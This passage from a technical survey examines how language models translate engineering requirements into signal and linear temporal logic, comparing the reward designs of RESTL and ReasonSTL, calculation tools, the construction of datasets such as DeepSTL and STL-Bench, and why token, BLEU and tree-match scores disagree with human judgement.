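One of the examples also shows that the right formula can be hard to determine. A requirement states that an aircraft's attitude angle must be a weighted average of two sensor modules' readings, *unless* the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o treated the exceptions as extra conditions, so its formula requires the angle to be the average whenever both modules are in use and neither exception applies. Ma and colleagues count this as an error because their reference formula uses "until". But "until" requires one of the exceptions to occur eventually, so a flight that used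 both modules throughout and never regained GPS would violate the reference formula, and many engineers would probably prefer GPT-4o's version.

### What would have to change for STL?

English et al. write that their approach extends easily to STL, but they tested it only on logic without time limits. Ma et al. and Andresel et al. leave STL to future work. Ye et al. point out that most translation research has dealt with logics without time limits, in which a condition is just a symbol and the translation doesn't have to handle units, thresholds or the conversion of times.

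**Time intervals** are fairly easy to add to a grammar by requiring two numbers in brackets after each temporal operator. The grammar would do little to guide the model's choice of numbers, however, because almost any digit can follow another. The program would also need to check separately that the first number is no larger than the second. In Req2LTL, each "Eventually", "Globally" and "Until" node would need fields for the two bounds, and step 3 would have to recognise phrases such as "within 500 time units" and decide which node they belong to. Such phrases would be new to the system, since Ma and colleagues left requirements such as "within 5 seconds" out of their dataset.

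**Numerical predicates** already fit into Req2LTL's tree, where each condition has a variable, a relation and a value, though each condition would also need a unit. A grammar could allow only signal names that exist in the system, so a model could not write `rotational_speed` when the trace contains `rpm`. But it could not choose the right one of the satellite's four angular velocity signals, since all four names would be allowed.

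The solver in LTLGuard would need the largest change. Suppose one formula is G[0,10](speed > 50) and another is F[5,8](speed < 40). They conflict because the speed cannot be above 50 and below 40 at the same instant. An LTL solver would miss this conflict because replacing predicates with names loses the connection between them. If the second formula were F[11,20](speed < 40), the formulas would not conflict, so a solver has to account for both the speed thresholds and the time intervals.

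Even then, it could not check whether 50 was in the right unit. A language model can convert units as it writes the formula, but a calculator is more reliable, so Ye and colleagues give their model calculation tools.

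## What do reinforcement learning and calculation tools add?

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce reference formulas token by token. This teaches meaning only weakly, because writing F instead of G is only one wrong token out of perhaps 25, while a correct formula in a different notation may differ from the reference at several tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a formula, a program gives the finished formula a score called a reward, and training makes formulas with high rewards more likely. This helps the model capture a requirement's meaning only if correct formulas get higher rewards than wrong ones.

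### RESTL: four rewards

The team behind KGST applied this idea to STL in a system called RESTL, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, started from a LLaMA 3-8B model that they had fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas. They then trained it further using four measures of how good a formula is:

- Shared predicates: the number of predicates that the generated and reference formulas have in common, divided by the number in the reference.
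- Similarity to the requirement: a language model turns the formula back into English using fixed templates. An encoder such as BERT converts this sentence and the original requirement into vectors, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between them.
- Length: 1 minus the difference in length between the two formulas, as a fraction of the reference formula's length.
- ROUGE-L: the longest series of tokens that appears in both formulas in the same order, relative to their lengths.

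In one example, the rear brake must activate if the radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse gear. The fine-tuned model left out the gear condition, so its formula has two of the three predicates and scores 2/3 on the first measure. An unnecessary predicate would not lower this score, but it would usually lower the scores for length and ROUGE-L.

RESTL doesn't use the measures directly as rewards. It trains four reward models, one for each measure, to predict which of two formulas scores higher. The generator writes several formulas for a requirement, and a program pairs them up and labels the higher-scoring one in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". If a reward model gives them the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability it assigns to the right choice is:

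p = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, give a probability of 0.73, and training pushes this towards 1. The method resembles training on human preferences, but the preferences come from the four measures. Once trained, a reward model takes only the requirement and the generated formula as input, so it does not need a reference.

Fang and colleagues trained each reward model on easy examples first, which were formulas with few predicates for the predicate measure and short formulas for the length measure. The reward models then picked the chosen formula in 78% to 84% of pairs, compared with 75% to 79% when the order was random. They were still wrong on about one pair in five, even though they only had to predict the measures.

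The final reward is a weighted sum of the four scores, with weights of 0.2 for predicates, 0.25 for similarity, 0.35 for length and 0.2 for ROUGE-L. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point.

### Would these rewards catch F written for G?

One mistake that Fang and colleagues want to prevent concerns two signals. Whenever z₁ is below 0.2 between times 10 and 150, z₂ must remain below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. The reference formula is:

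G[10,150]((z₁ < 0.2) → G[1,3](z₂ < 0.3))

The fine-tuned model wrote F[1,3] instead of G[1,3], so z₂ has to be below 0.3 only for an instant. The table shows three of the measures, applied directly to this formula and to a correct one that writes G as ¬F¬. For ROUGE-L, each symbol or number counts as one token.

| Measure | Weight | Wrong: F[1,3](z₂ < 0.3) | Correct: ¬F[1,3]¬(z₂ < 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
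| Shared predicates | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 0.35 | 1 | 0.94 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Weighted sum, at most 0.75 | | 0.742 | 0.714 |

The wrong formula loses only 0.008 of the possible 0.75, while the correct one loses more than four times as much. Three of the four measures therefore barely penalize the error, and together they give the wrong formula a higher score than the correct one.

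Only the similarity of the back-translation could still reverse the ranking, and it would have to be at least 0.11 higher for the correct formula. But the two back-translations might differ only in that one says "at some time" and the other says "at all times", and encoders of this kind often give similar vectors to sentences that share most of their words.

Training on pairs could help, because the label records only which formula scored higher, not by how much. A reward model trained on many pairs that differ only in F and G could learn to separate them clearly. But RESTL selects candidates whose texts differ as much as possible, which probably makes such pairs rare.

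### What each reward contributed

Fang and colleagues also trained versions with only one reward and with one reward removed. The table gives formula accuracy (the share of matching tokens) on the dataset they had used for KGST.

| Reward | With this reward alone | With the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Shared predicates | 0.603 | 0.657 |
| Similarity to the requirement | 0.617 | 0.642 |
| Length | 0.595 | 0.664 |
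| ROUGE-L | 0.628 | 0.631 |

The fine-tuned model scored 0.496 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 with all four rewards. Removing the ROUGE-L reward lowered the score most, but this result is partly circular, since ROUGE-L and formula accuracy both measure agreement with the reference text. The differences between reward combinations are also small, and Fang and colleagues report a variation of about ±0.02 for the full system.

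Rewarding length alone raised the score by 0.10, more than half of the total improvement. A formula can have the right length and still use F where G is correct, so some of the gain may come from matching the dataset's style.

There is some evidence that the meaning improved too. Wrong operators fell from 39 to 15 in a sample of 100 formulas, and annotators who didn't know which system had written each formula usually preferred RESTL's. Their preference may partly reflect readability, which they also judged and which the length reward was meant to improve.

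Like RESTL, the system in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) rewards text overlap. It uses a model with only 0.5 billion parameters to translate instructions for drones. The model first learned to write out its reasoning before each formula. Reinforcement learning then rewarded valid syntax, the format and length of the reasoning, and a high BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of tokens match the reference. In the example above, BLEU would give about 0.89 to the wrong formula and 0.75 to the correct one with ¬F¬.

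The trained model nevertheless matched 98.0% of the reference formulas exactly, compared with 93.3% after fine-tuning without written reasoning. Its test and training sentences came from the same dataset, so there was little reason for its notation to differ from the references. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of written reasoning and reinforcement learning, but Ping and colleagues also show that accuracy rose in both stages of training.

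### ReasonSTL: calculation by tools

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to ask for a calculation. Ye and colleagues did this with ReasonSTL, which is based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It has four tools:

| Tool | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 minutes | 1800 seconds |
| Unit conversion | 10,000 feet, to metres | 3048 |
| Arithmetic | 2 × 900 | 1800 |
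| Time difference | 8:00 to 8:15 | 900 seconds |

Take the requirement that an aircraft must be above 10,000 ft and flying at 200 knots or more within half an hour. ReasonSTL would handle it like this:

1. The model reads "within half an hour" as a deadline and sends the duration to the first tool, which returns 1800.
2. It asks for 10,000 feet in metres. The tool multiplies by 0.3048 and returns 3048.
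3. It asks for 200 knots in metres per second and gets 102.89.
4. It decides that both conditions must hold at the same instant and writes the formula as a tree.

The tree has "Finally", another name for F, at the top:

- Finally [0, 1800]
  - and
    - altitude > 3048
    - speed ≥ 102.89

This gives the formula F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89). Rounding 200 knots up from 102.889 to 102.89 metres per second makes the formula slightly too strict.

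The tools do the arithmetic, but the model still selects what to calculate and where to put the result in the formula. It could use the same correct numbers to write F[0,1800](altitude > 3048) ∧ F[0,1800](speed ≥ 102.89). An aircraft would satisfy this formula if it climbed above 10,000 feet after ten minutes, came back down, and reached 200 knots after 25 minutes.

### How ReasonSTL earns its rewards

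ReasonSTL earns separate rewards for the final formula and for the steps before it. For the final formula, a program compares the generated tree with the reference tree from the top down. If an operator is wrong, nothing below it earns credit. The result is a match between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

- 1 if the trees match completely
- 0.3 × the match if they don't

A match of 0.8 therefore earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. This reduction matters because the model writes eight formulas for each requirement, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two formulas match completely, four have a match of 0.8 and two have a match of 0. If the match itself were the reward, the average would be 0.65, and training would make the four nearly correct formulas more likely. With the reduction, the average is 0.37 and those four earn only 0.24, so training makes them less likely.

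Tree matching penalizes the F-for-G mistake much more heavily than RESTL's measures do. In the example with z₁ and z₂, the wrong operator and the predicate below it get no credit. If all five nodes count equally, the match is 0.6 and the reward is 0.18. But a correct formula that writes G as ¬F¬ would get the same 0.18, because the matcher accounts for reordering in "and" and "or" but not for other equivalent forms.

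The matcher also tolerates differences of up to 0.1 in thresholds and time bounds. This tolerance appears to be absolute, in which case it can hide serious errors. The formula for the earlier robot-arm requirement uses coordinates in metres, so the matcher would treat limits of 5 millimetres and 5 centimetres around the target as equivalent, because they differ by only 0.045.

For each intermediate step, a program checks whether the model chose a suitable tool, gave it valid inputs and used the result consistently. A correct step scores 1 if the final formula is completely right and 0.5 if it isn't. All steps after an incorrect one score 0. The table shows how this would work for the aircraft.

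| Attempt | Duration | Altitude | Speed | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct numbers, but G instead of F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Altitude converted to kilometres | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | less than 0.3 |

The 0.5 limit gives the model less reason to make correct tool calls that don't lead to a correct formula. The rule about later steps can be unfair, as in the last row, where the speed conversion is correct and doesn't depend on the altitude. The rule makes more sense when one calculation uses the result of another.

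A model trained with these checks also learns the dataset's conventions, including its rule that "rises above" normally describes a state. For the relief valve, the model would then favour formula A even if the engineer meant formula B.

### How much did the tools help?

Ye and colleagues trained several versions of the model and tested them on their own dataset, STL-Bench. Here, formula accuracy is the share of formulas whose whole tree matches the reference, so a formula with one wrong operator counts as wrong. The figures are for the English requirements.

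| Version | Formula accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without further training | 0.07 |
| Imitation only | 0.20 |
| Short imitation stage, then reinforcement learning | 0.42 |
| The same, with written reasoning, tools and rewards for steps | 0.51 |

Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain. It worked almost as well without the imitation stage, reaching 0.41 without tools and 0.50 with them, but needed more training steps. Imitation mainly helped the model learn the output format sooner.

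The final gain of 0.09 does not show what the tools contribute by themselves, because that version also wrote out its reasoning, earned rewards for intermediate steps and trained for 5,000 reinforcement-learning steps instead of 3,000. An experiment with the same reasoning and training but no tools would isolate the tools' effect. Scores rose more on Chinese requirements, from 0.33 to 0.47. On about 200 requirements in both languages that people wrote without templates, they rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

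The improved system took about five days to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 20 hours for the version without tools, and it handles 2.3 requirements per second instead of 6.1. That is still fast enough for most engineering work, where checking a formula takes far longer than generating it.

About 73% of the requirements in STL-Bench need some calculation, so the dataset suits a system with calculation tools. Even so, about half of ReasonSTL's formulas didn't match the reference. Some of the mismatched formulas were correct in substance, but Ye and colleagues say the system isn't accurate enough for unsupervised use where safety is at stake.

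### Which errors can tools remove?

Tools can remove errors in calculation, provided the model asks for the right one. An example from Ye and Yin shows how much this leaves. A delivery robot must stay still in a room for the first 15 minutes after 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, and deliver it within two minutes. Its speed must stay below 2 metres per second throughout. A small model without tools wrote:

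F[0,15](robot_moving = 0)

A duration tool would replace 15 with 900, because the formula counts seconds. The robot would still have to stand still only for an instant during the first 15 minutes, rather than throughout, because the formula would still have F instead of G. The pickup, the delivery and the speed limit would still be missing. The time-difference tool could calculate that the pickup must take place between 900 and 1200 seconds, but only if the model included the pickup.

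| Tools can correct | Tools cannot correct |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes written as 15 seconds | F written for G |
| A wrong conversion from feet to metres | A unit that doesn't match the signal |
| A mistake in adding or multiplying times | A missing condition |
| A wrong interval between two clock times | An operator with the wrong scope |

In the unit row, if the altitude signal is in feet and the model requests a conversion to metres, the tool will correctly return 3048, but the formula will be wrong. The system's documentation has to supply the signal's unit.

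ReasonSTL itself made the scope error described earlier for the antenna requirement, although all its numbers were right.

Nor can tools or training supply a threshold or trigger that nobody wrote down, as Ye and Yin point out.

### Rewarding equivalent formulas

A reward based on meaning would give the same score to G[1,3](z₂ < 0.3) and ¬F[1,3]¬(z₂ < 0.3), and a lower score to F[1,3](z₂ < 0.3). None of the three STL systems described here uses such a reward, but two recent systems for other formal languages come closer to doing so.

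*NeuroNL2LTL* uses a solver during training. A formula earns reward if it is grammatical, if at least one trace satisfies it and at least one violates it, and if it needs little repair. The trace conditions exclude contradictions and formulas that are always true, such as the survey answer about the vehicle's speed. But the reward doesn't depend on the requirement. A model could get the full reward by writing G(p → F q) every time, so it has to learn what requirements mean in the earlier imitation stage.

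The reward still helped, raising the share of formulas equivalent to the reference from 18.2% to 27.8%. More formulas passed the checks, and among those that passed, the share equivalent to the reference also rose, from about a quarter to about a third. Most of the remaining errors were formulas that passed every check but differed in meaning from the reference, often because an operator had the wrong scope.

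Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, check equivalence itself. They work with SystemVerilog assertions, which state how the signals in a digital circuit must behave over clock cycles. Their program tests whether the reference implies the generated assertion and whether the generated assertion implies the reference, up to a limited number of cycles. The result determines how much weight the assertion gets in training:

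| Result | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each implies the other, so they are equivalent | 1.0 |
| Only the reference implies the generated assertion, which is too weak | 0.6 |
| Only the generated assertion implies the reference, so it is too strict | 0.4 |
| Neither implies the other, or the program cannot tell | 0 |

On the STL example, this scheme would correctly score the version with ¬F¬ (1.0) above the version with F (0.6). However, it scores weak formulas too highly. Every reference implies an always-true formula, so such a formula would score 0.6, while one that was correct except for a slightly short deadline would score 0.4. Monitoring and falsification need the opposite order, because weak formulas are the ones that miss failures.

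Zou and colleagues limit this problem by using the weights together with a larger "teacher" model. The teacher is given the reference assertion and indicates which tokens the smaller model should have preferred, so a weak assertion isn't simply copied. The smaller model ended up 7.5 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on assertions with bounded delays and 11.4 points more accurate on those with no time limit. The equivalence checker can't directly explain the second gain, because it doesn't handle assertions without a time limit and gives them no weight. An earlier training stage that emphasised temporal operators may have contributed.

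An equivalence reward for STL would need a checker that handles numerical thresholds as well as time intervals. It would be simpler to evaluate both formulas on a set of traces and reward agreement. Suppose z₁ is below 0.2 only at time 20, and z₂ is below 0.3 only from 22 to 22.5. The formula with F accepts this trace and the one with G rejects it, so the mistake would lower the reward. If z₂ stayed at 0.1 throughout, both formulas would accept the trace and the mistake would not affect the reward. The set would therefore have to include traces that distinguish a correct formula from the wrong ones a model is likely to write.

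## How accurate are the translations, and what do the scores measure?

DeepSTL scored 0.987 on its own test sentences, and the much newer ReasonSTL scored 0.51 on its own. These scores come from different tests and scoring rules, so the lower one doesn't mean that translation got worse. DeepSTL's score is the average share of matching tokens, on sentences that a program wrote from templates. ReasonSTL's is the share of formulas that match the reference completely, on requirements full of units and clock times. Published accuracy figures often differ in this way, so comparing them requires checking both the test sentences and the scoring rule.

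### Where the test sentences come from

An engineer starts with a sentence and needs a formula, but the main STL datasets were mostly built by starting with a formula and producing a sentence for it.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the formulas | Source of the sentences | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL | 120,000 | random draws from a restricted grammar | templates | varied wording, meaningful signal names |
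| NL2TL | about 28,000 | mostly random draws | mostly GPT-3, corrected by people | signals, thresholds and units |
| STL-DivEn | 16,000 | GPT-4, checked by people | GPT-4, checked by people | requirements from real documents |
| STL-Bench | 28,880 | templates for engineering scenarios | DeepSeek-Chat | requirements from real documents |

To make DeepSTL's random formulas realistic, He and colleagues counted how often each operator appeared in the 130 published requirements they had collected and drew operators at similar rates. The corpus's sentences average 38 words but use only 265 different words, not counting signal names. DeepSTL's grammar covers nearly all of the simplest published formulas, 42% of the "temporal response" group and about a third of those with nested operators.

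He and colleagues also sorted the published requirements by how clear their English was. They found 46 that were clear, 43 that an expert would have to interpret, and 41 that lacked key information. One requirement in the second group is that a vehicle must stay in its lane if its actuators make this possible. The published formula expresses that condition as an upper limit on a variable, τ, that the English doesn't mention. A sentence generated from a formula rarely has this problem, because everything in the sentence comes from the formula. DeepSTL's test set therefore contains almost no requirements like those in the second and third groups, which made up 65% of the published sample.

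For NL2TL, Chen and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate random formulas into English, and people then corrected the sentences. Some of the formulas made no practical sense. In a second version of the process, GPT-3 also translated its sentence back into a formula, which tended to replace the nonsensical formulas with ones a person might express. Annotators could then check about 120 pairs an hour instead of 80. They produced about 15,000 pairs in 150 hours, and Chen and colleagues added 5,000 from a robot-navigation dataset and 8,000 from DeepSTL. A model trained on GPT-3's uncorrected pairs was about 10 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the corrected pairs.

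STL-DivEn began with 120 pairs that six experts wrote about driving, robotics and electronics. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five representative pairs as examples and asked it to write new sentences and their formulas. A program removed pairs with invalid syntax and pairs too similar to existing ones, and seven trained annotators spent two months checking the rest. The finished dataset is much more varied than DeepSTL, with 4,954 different words and an average of 20 operators per formula, compared with 7 in DeepSTL. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss patterns that occur in real requirements.

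STL-Bench is the only one of the four designed around calculation. Ye and colleagues defined 33 scenarios, such as parking a car or running a boiler, and 41 signals. A template fixes the operators, numbers and signals, and a language model then writes a matching requirement in English or Chinese. The most common calculation is converting a duration. Half of the pairs are fairly simple, with one or two operators and at most three predicates, while the hardest 5% have six to eight predicates and calculations that depend on one another. People checked only a sample of the pairs.

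Most test sentences in these datasets come from the same process as the training sentences, so a model can do well by learning the patterns of the template or language model that generated them. Sentences from another source give a better idea of how accurately it would translate a new engineer's requirements. Chen and colleagues collected 100 instructions from volunteers for this purpose. Their larger T5 model got 2.5% of the GPT-3-assisted test items wrong, but the lowest error rate on the volunteers' instructions was 9.9%. STL-Bench includes roughly 200 hand-written requirements for the same purpose.

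### What each score counts

DeepSTL's formula accuracy is the share of tokens that match the reference position by position. If the reference is "always ( x > 0 )" and the model writes y in place of x, five of the six tokens match and the score is 5/6, even though the formula is about the wrong signal. Fang and colleagues adopted this definition for KGST, and their RESTL paper also describes formula accuracy as token-level matching.

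Template accuracy works the same way but uses a placeholder for each predicate, so wrong names and thresholds don't lower the score. In the example above, it would be 1.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts matching runs of tokens regardless of their position. For each run length from one to four tokens, it calculates the share of runs in the generated formula that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the generated formula is shorter than the reference.

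Chen and colleagues count a formula as correct only if every part of it is correct, because a small difference can change the meaning completely. They also say that the field needs a better measure, since this one gives a nearly correct formula the same score as a nonsensical one. Ye and colleagues' formula accuracy is also all-or-nothing, but it compares the trees described earlier instead of text. Their "format accuracy" compares the same trees with all signal names, thresholds and time bounds hidden.

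A simple relief-valve requirement shows how much the choice of score matters. Take this reference formula, which has 18 tokens:

always ( p > 8 -> eventually [ 0 : 2 ] ( open = 1 ) )

The table gives the scores of three other formulas.

| Change from the reference | Meaning | Token match | BLEU | Tree match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always" in place of "eventually" | different | 0.94 | 0.84 | no |
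| "p <= 8 or …" in place of "p > 8 -> …" | same | 0.89 | 0.73 | no |
| an extra pair of brackets around everything | same | 0.06 | 0.89 | yes |

Only the first formula is wrong, yet it has the highest token score. It requires the valve to open immediately and stay open for two seconds. The extra brackets don't change the meaning, but the first one shifts every later token, so only one of the 18 tokens still matches. He et al. point out the same bias in template accuracy. Tree matching gives the right result for the first and third formulas, but it rejects the second because that formula uses an equivalent "or" in place of the implication.

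An equivalence checker would get all three right. Ye and Yin define a correct translation by its meaning, so they consider exact matching insufficient. But full equivalence checking is difficult for STL. *SCP-NL2TL*, a paper about deciding when to trust a translation, uses a more limited checker that puts formulas into a standard form. It can match formulas whose conditions are in a different order, and it can match ¬(a ∧ b) with ¬a ∨ ¬b. It would probably miss equivalences that depend on the time intervals, such as the one in formula C for the relief valve, where F[0,2] open ∧ G[0,10] open means the same as G[0,10] open.

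People can in principle recognise equivalent formulas, but the human scores in these papers measure different things. The five students who judged KGST accepted a formula only if its operators, values, syntax and meaning were all correct. For RESTL, annotators compared two formulas and judged which was better, considering readability when both were correct. RESTL's formula won 58.7% of the comparisons with KGST, lost 15.9% and tied the rest. These results show a clear preference for RESTL, but they don't show how many of its formulas were correct, so they can't be compared with KGST's 62.4%.

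### Scores from the GPT-4 period

Many of the accuracy figures still in circulation come from models of 2024 or earlier. They say little about current models, but they show how far the scores can disagree. Fang and colleagues tested several systems on both STL-DivEn and DeepSTL's corpus, with these results:

| System | Token match: STL-DivEn | Token match: DeepSTL | BLEU: STL-DivEn | BLEU: DeepSTL | Judged correct: STL-DivEn | Judged correct: DeepSTL |
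|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 53% | 49% |
| KGST | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 62% | 55% |

GPT-4's token-match score on DeepSTL's corpus was half its score on STL-DivEn, but its BLEU score was more than three times as high. The students accepted nearly the same share of its formulas on both. On DeepSTL's corpus, KGST's token-match score was double GPT-4's, but the students accepted only 6 percentage points more of its formulas. Much of KGST's lead on this corpus probably came from using the dataset's notation, which it had learned from the training pairs.

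GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because its prompt did not allow rise, fall or the past operators, which DeepSTL's reference formulas use. Chen and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 worked examples and tested it on 100 sentences from an adapted version of the same corpus, where it got 62% of the formulas completely right. All-or-nothing scoring is normally stricter than token matching, so GPT-4 should have scored below 0.23 on this test if the two tests had been comparable.

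DeepSTL's token score on its own corpus was 0.987 in the original paper and 0.20 in the later comparison. The later version was trained on 14,000 pairs instead of 97,200, which may explain much of the drop. But the students accepted 42% of its formulas, and an average token score of 0.20 means that at most 20% can have matched the reference exactly. If both figures are right, more than half of the accepted formulas differed from the reference in their text, which is surprising for a model that learned its notation from the same corpus.

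Later papers copied some of these figures. In the RESTL comparison, Fang and colleagues list scores for "DeepSeek-V1" that match the KGST paper's scores for DeepSeek-V3 to four decimal places on both datasets. The copying causes a bigger problem in the ReasonSTL paper, where Ye and colleagues report their own results on DeepSTL's corpus beside 0.5985 for RESTL, 0.4538 for KGST and 0.2002 for DeepSTL. Those three figures are token scores from the older papers, while the new results are the share of formulas that match completely. A formula with 17 of its 18 tokens right scores 0.94 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

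The older systems would probably score lower under the stricter rule. The combined list ranks RESTL above DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4, whose whole-formula scores are 0.57 and 0.52, but the figures don't support that ranking. They also don't show how far ReasonSTL is ahead of RESTL, though the lead is probably larger than it looks.

### Results from 2026

Ye and colleagues compared ReasonSTL with four general-purpose models, which received detailed prompts with worked examples. The table shows the share of formulas counted as correct. "Automatic" means a complete tree match, and "people" means that human judges accepted the formula's meaning. A dash means that Ye and colleagues reported no figure for that test.

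| System | STL-Bench English, automatic | STL-Bench English, people | STL-Bench Chinese, automatic | STL-Bench Chinese, people | Hand-written, automatic | DeepSTL corpus, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | – | 0.19 | – | – | 0.52 |
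| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.17 | – | 0.19 | – | – | 0.50 |

In the last column, ReasonSTL's figure is for the version without tools or written reasoning.

On the English requirements, ReasonSTL scores 25 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the automatic metric, but human judges rated the two level. The judges assessed only 100 formulas per language, so chance could move each of their scores by about 10 points either way, which is too little to explain the 25-point gap.

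The gap mostly reflects how the formulas were written. About half of the Claude formulas that people would accept failed the automatic comparison, but very few of ReasonSTL's did. This is expected, because ReasonSTL was rewarded in training for reproducing STL-Bench's reference trees, while the other models saw only a few examples of the format. If the judges had simply been generous, ReasonSTL's score would probably have risen too.

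Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to harmless variations, such as another name for the same signal or an equivalent form of the formula. Their format accuracy, which hides signal names and numbers, suggests that names explain the smaller part, since Claude's score on the English requirements rises only from 0.26 to 0.28. Most of the other formulas that people accepted must therefore have had a different arrangement of operators, or a layout that the program couldn't read. For example, a reference might limit the size of an angle with |x| < 5, while a model writes x < 5 and x > −5 as two conditions.

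The results on hand-written requirements support this explanation. The three systems scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.53 on them with the automatic comparison, so the gap almost vanished even without human judges. The people who wrote these requirements did not use the dataset's templates, so ReasonSTL's knowledge of the templates' conventions presumably helped it less.

ReasonSTL does about as well as much larger models while running on a company's own computer. But on STL-Bench, every system whose translations people checked got about half of the requirements wrong.

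Some of those errors depend on the dataset's conventions. Of 75 wrong formulas by GPT-5.4, 30 used rise or fall where the reference has a state condition. Ye and colleagues count this as a mistake under their convention for phrases such as "surges past", although an engineer could reasonably mean the event. GPT-5.4's score of 0.22 therefore partly measures how often it guessed a convention that the sentence doesn't state.

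The figure of about 50% may not hold for newer models. Judging by the version number in *SCP-NL2TL*, GPT-5.4, for example, dates from March 2026, so the table doesn't show what the best models could do at the end of that year.

### A 48% error rate and a 2% error rate

The largest gap between a general model and a specialised one is on NL2TL's data. *SCP-NL2TL* gives an error rate of 48% for GPT-5.2 on the STL items, with twenty worked examples in the prompt and answers scored by the limited equivalence checker described above. The much smaller T5 model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset had an error rate of about 2%.

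It is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 understands English so much less well than T5, particularly because these sentences have placeholders instead of signals and units. One of the items that GPT-5.2 got "wrong" suggests a better explanation. The sentence makes prop_2 depend on prop_1 and adds that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The two formulas are:

- Reference: globally (prop_1 imply globally[3,12] prop_2)
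- GPT-5.2: globally[3,12] (prop_1 imply prop_2)

In the reference, the rule applies at all times, and whenever prop_1 is true, prop_2 must hold from 3 to 12 time units later. GPT-5.2's translation treats "this scenario" as the whole conditional, so its rule applies only from time 3 to time 12. This reading of the English is at least as natural. The sentence also contains "always" only once, while the reference has "globally" twice because it treats the conditional as a standing rule. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to add the extra "globally", but one that has seen only twenty may not.

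T5's low error rate shows that a small model can learn a consistent set of conventions very well. This could help a company that has settled on its own conventions and has enough examples of them. But T5 may not choose the right formula for an engineer who uses "this scenario" differently, since its error rate was higher on the volunteers' instructions.

Differences in convention probably don't explain all of GPT-5.2's errors. Its error rate was 42% on formulas with one or two conditions, 43% on those with three and 55% on those with four or more. If it had only misunderstood the dataset's conventions, there would be less reason to expect more errors on longer formulas, although they also have more places where conventions can differ. Nobody has published a human check of these formulas like the one for STL-Bench, so it is unknown what share of the 48% are real mistakes.

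### Valid formulas and correct formulas in LTL

LTL has no thresholds or clock times, so equivalence is much easier to check than in STL. Several recent LTL studies therefore show more clearly how often a well-formed formula has the right meaning.

For the four small models that Andresel and colleagues tested with a basic prompt, dividing the share of correct formulas by the share of valid ones gives the share of valid formulas that were also correct:

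| Model | Valid | Correct | Correct among the valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4% | 31.4% | 61% |
| Third model | 10.0% | 7.1% | 71% |
| Fourth model | 47.1% | 24.2% | 51% |

The models differed enormously in how often they wrote valid LTL, but for every model, between about half and three quarters of the valid formulas were correct. A score that only checks syntax would be nearly perfect for Qwen2.5-14B, even though more than a quarter of its formulas were wrong. The gap between validity and correctness may be wider in STL, where a valid formula can also have the wrong unit, threshold or deadline.

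The difficulty of the formulas also affects the average. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts every formula equivalent to the reference as correct, and relates each model's success to four measures of complexity. Success fell as the smallest equivalent formula grew, as temporal operators nested more deeply, and as the automaton for the formula needed more states. An automaton is a machine that reads a run and accepts it if the formula is true, using its states to keep track of what it has read. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently.

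The same model's average score can therefore vary with the mix of requirements in the dataset. If a model translates 80% of simple requirements correctly and 30% of nested ones, it would score 70% on a test with four simple requirements for every nested one, and 55% on a test with equal numbers of each. The structural measures predict difficulty better than the number of conditions does. In the LTL part of *SCP-NL2TL*, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 65% on formulas with one or two conditions, compared with 50% on longer ones. Almost all of its errors on the short formulas were wrong operators or wrong scope.

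Some papers also give a model several attempts. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each, which produced 450 formulas, and accepted any that were logically equivalent to a human translation. It reports the results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts were correct, this is:

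pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If two of five formulas are correct, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and pass@5 is 1. Pass@1 is the relevant score for anyone who plans to use the first formula a model writes. Pass@5 is useful only to an engineer who can pick out a correct formula from the five, and the experiments on people's judgement suggest that many can't.

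### Errors in the reference formulas

All the automatic scores depend on the reference being right. When the reference is wrong, a correct translation counts as an error, and a model that has learned the dataset's mistakes can get a perfect score.

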